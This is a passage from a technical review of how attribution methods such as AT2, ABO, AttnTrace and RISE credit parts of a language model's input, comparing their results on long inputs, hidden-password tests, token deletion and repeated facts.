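All four methods did worse on the datasets with longer passages. With two long passages, the attention-based methods tended to favor the earlier one, while gradients and token replacement favored the later one. These preferences remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so they come from position, not content.

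Even the longest inputs tested probably average only about 1,400 characters, or 350 tokens. The paper gives their average length as 1,409 without a unit, but the average in the shortest dataset is 37.9, and a typical context there, "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta", has about that many characters. The weaker explanations at 350 tokens are poor evidence about a million tokens, because the datasets differ in more than length. The short ones consist of single sentences, while the long ones contain paragraphs full of other names. In about half of the failures that Sun and colleagues examined in one of the longer datasets, the highlights fell on a name or description near the answer. Such an error would matter little to a reader who only needs to find the right paragraph.

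Sun's thesis reprints this study as a chapter, so it doesn't provide an independent result. It also concludes, more broadly, that highlights with high faithfulness scores aren't necessarily good guides to how a model used its context.

### Longer inputs with a hidden message

The next test varies length more cleanly. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented an experiment with an invented password hidden in unrelated text. The model had to repeat the password, and every method had to divide 100 percent of the credit among the input tokens. The researchers counted how much of it went to the system instructions, the hidden message and the question, which they treat as the only tokens that matter. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

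| Input length in tokens | Equal credit for every token | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 20.4% | 45.3% |
| 3,000 | 2.4% | 14.4% | 27.8% |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution errors get worse as the input grows. The total share of credit that AT2 gives to irrelevant text does grow, to more than 94 percent at 10,000 tokens, but that credit is spread over far more irrelevant tokens. Per token, AT2 separates relevant from irrelevant text better in the longer input. An average relevant token gets 3.3 times the credit of an average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as much at 10,000.

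Which of these matters depends on how someone reads the map. A reader who adds up credit by chapter would see mostly noise, because thousands of tiny scores add up to more than the message's score. A reader who looks at the top-ranked tokens might find the message, unless a few irrelevant tokens score much higher than average. That is a risk, since Zhang and colleagues found that much of AT2's misplaced credit went to function words and punctuation.

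ABO, their own method, stands for "Attention Bias Optimization". It adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the attention score of each token *i*, in every head and layer, and searches for the values that minimize

$$-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards a higher probability of the answer. The second penalizes boosting many tokens at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The final $\alpha_i$ is the credit assigned to token $i$.

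ABO gives the relevant tokens about twice to nearly three times as much credit as AT2 does, but it needs a separate search for every answer. A high value means that the answer would become more likely if the model paid more attention to that token, which is slightly different from the model having used it. A passage that the model gave little attention could therefore get a high value if it supported the answer. DySCO raised the same problem.

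Zhang and colleagues also deleted tokens from long question-answering inputs, starting with the lowest-ranked, and checked whether Qwen3-14B still answered correctly:

| Tokens deleted | Equal credit | Gradient size | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

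AT2 was good at identifying text the model didn't need. Deleting half of the input lowered the score by only about one point more than deleting a tenth. AT2 was much less reliable at identifying the small part that mattered. A map of a million-token input depends on finding that part, because even 5 percent of the input would be 50,000 tokens.

### When a fact appears more than once

All these comparisons assume that removing text reveals whether a model used it, but that assumption fails when the input repeats information. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, describe someone who asks the way to a café. Two people tell him to turn left, a third tells him to turn right, and he turns left. If either of the first two answers were removed, he would still turn left because the other remains.

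When a model reads two copies of a fact, attention might give each copy 0.4, while removing one copy at a time gives both a score of zero. The attention weights are the better guide to what the heads read. The zeros correctly predict the effect of removing one copy, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that neither copy mattered.

Random ablations partly solve this because they sometimes remove all the copies. Suppose an answer survives as long as one of *k* copies remains, and each passage stays in the input with probability *p*. A copy makes a difference only when the other *k* − 1 are gone, so its average effect is

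$$(1-p)^{k-1}$$

| Copies of the fact | One removed at a time | Half of the text kept | One tenth of the text kept | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

AT2's training keeps half of the tokens, so a fact with ten copies would seem almost irrelevant because at least one copy would usually remain. This could easily happen in a million tokens of contracts or emails, which often repeat names, dates and clauses. Keeping only a tenth of the text makes the effect visible, but the shortened input is very different from the one the model read.

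The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages a passage's effect over every possible order of adding the passages. It divides credit equally among copies of the same passage, much as attention does. In the HotpotQA test, Shapley estimates reached a precision of 0.75, compared with 0.27 for removing single passages, but they took 145 seconds per answer. Exact calculation becomes impossible with more than a few dozen passages.

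Sengupta and colleagues prefer a different solution, RISE, which credits a passage only for information about the output that the rest of the context doesn't contain. They say that RISE would credit the first person at the café and give the second close to nothing. But their formula gives both people zero, as they note in a corollary, because each is redundant given the other. The formula also contradicts their proposition that adding redundant text leaves the other scores unchanged, since adding a copy of a passage would reduce the original's score to zero.

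In the test with GPT-2 and overlapping passages, RISE and removing one passage at a time produced identical figures, including the spread across the 30 examples. At least in this test, RISE therefore seems to have the same weakness as removing one passage at a time, which it was meant to fix. Attention scores were split among the overlapping passages. They also ranked the passages badly, since removing the top-ranked ones hurt the answer less, on average, than removing the lowest-ranked ones, though the spread was wide. GPT-2's strong attention sink on the first token may have inflated the score of whichever passage came first.

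### Other distortions in removal scores

Some text is necessary for an answer without being evidence for it. In one example from Sengupta and colleagues, ablation gave 92 percent of the credit to the question and 8 percent to a single passage, because the model can't answer a question it doesn't see. A map meant to show which documents a model used should divide credit only among the documents. Otherwise, a method can score well on the hidden-password test by giving all its credit to the question and none to the password.

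The amount of text that remains can also distort a comparison. One common test keeps only the highlighted tokens and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If one method highlights 80 percent of the text and another 10 percent, the first will usually look better, even if its ranking is worse. The same problem arises if a test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, because a method that gives everything a high score then keeps nearly all the text. A fair comparison must keep the same number of tokens for every method. Zhang and colleagues did this in their deletion test, so the amount of text can't explain the difference they found between AT2 and ABO.

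Removing text also leaves more attention for the text that remains, so deleting an irrelevant chapter may make the right answer more likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise is one reason the ablation-based methods did worse than AttnTrace. Blocking attention to the chapter, as AT2's training does, wouldn't avoid the effect, because blocked tokens also drop out of the softmax.

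An attribution method can score well on removal tests and still do poorly when the source is known. Integrated gradients and the last-layer attention head both scored well when Sun and colleagues removed the highlighted tokens, but neither helped much in telling whether a model had answered from the passage or from memory. Tests with a known source are narrow, since they involve short answers and false statements, but they better test whether an attribution map identifies the source of an answer.

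### How long the tested inputs were

| Method and test | Models | Longest inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2, predicting removals | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini, a 7B reasoning model | 20,000 characters (about 5,000 tokens) in the long-document set | About as good as many ablations of the same input |
| AT2, hidden password | Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B, a 14B reasoning model | 10,000 tokens | 5 to 6% of the credit on relevant tokens |
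| AttnTrace, planted text | Llama-3.1-8B and others | 18,409 words on average (about 25,000 tokens) | Precision 0.96 |
| MechLight, known source | Five models, 1.5B to 7B | Probably about 350 tokens on average | Best of four methods, but weaker on longer passages |
| Attention, overlapping passages | GPT-2 | At most 1,024 tokens | Credit split among the passages |

All of these tests use inputs far shorter than a million tokens. The set with the longest inputs averages about 25,000 tokens, and it tests whether a method can find planted instructions, not whether it can predict the effect of removing text.

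AttnTrace doesn't need so much computation that it would be ruled out at a million tokens. It processes thirty subsets, each with 40 percent of the text, which add up to 12 times the input at any length. In the tests, it took roughly 8 to 13 times as long as plain averaging. AT2 needs even less computation once trained, but training it on million-token inputs would mean processing 64 billion tokens, so anyone who uses it at that length will probably rely on coefficients from much shorter texts. Query-focused heads carried over fairly well from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, but nobody has checked whether AT2's coefficients do.

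Checking the attributions would take far less compute than training. For ten inputs of a million tokens each, testing a hundred random removals per input would take 1,000 runs on about half a million tokens each, or 500 million tokens in total.
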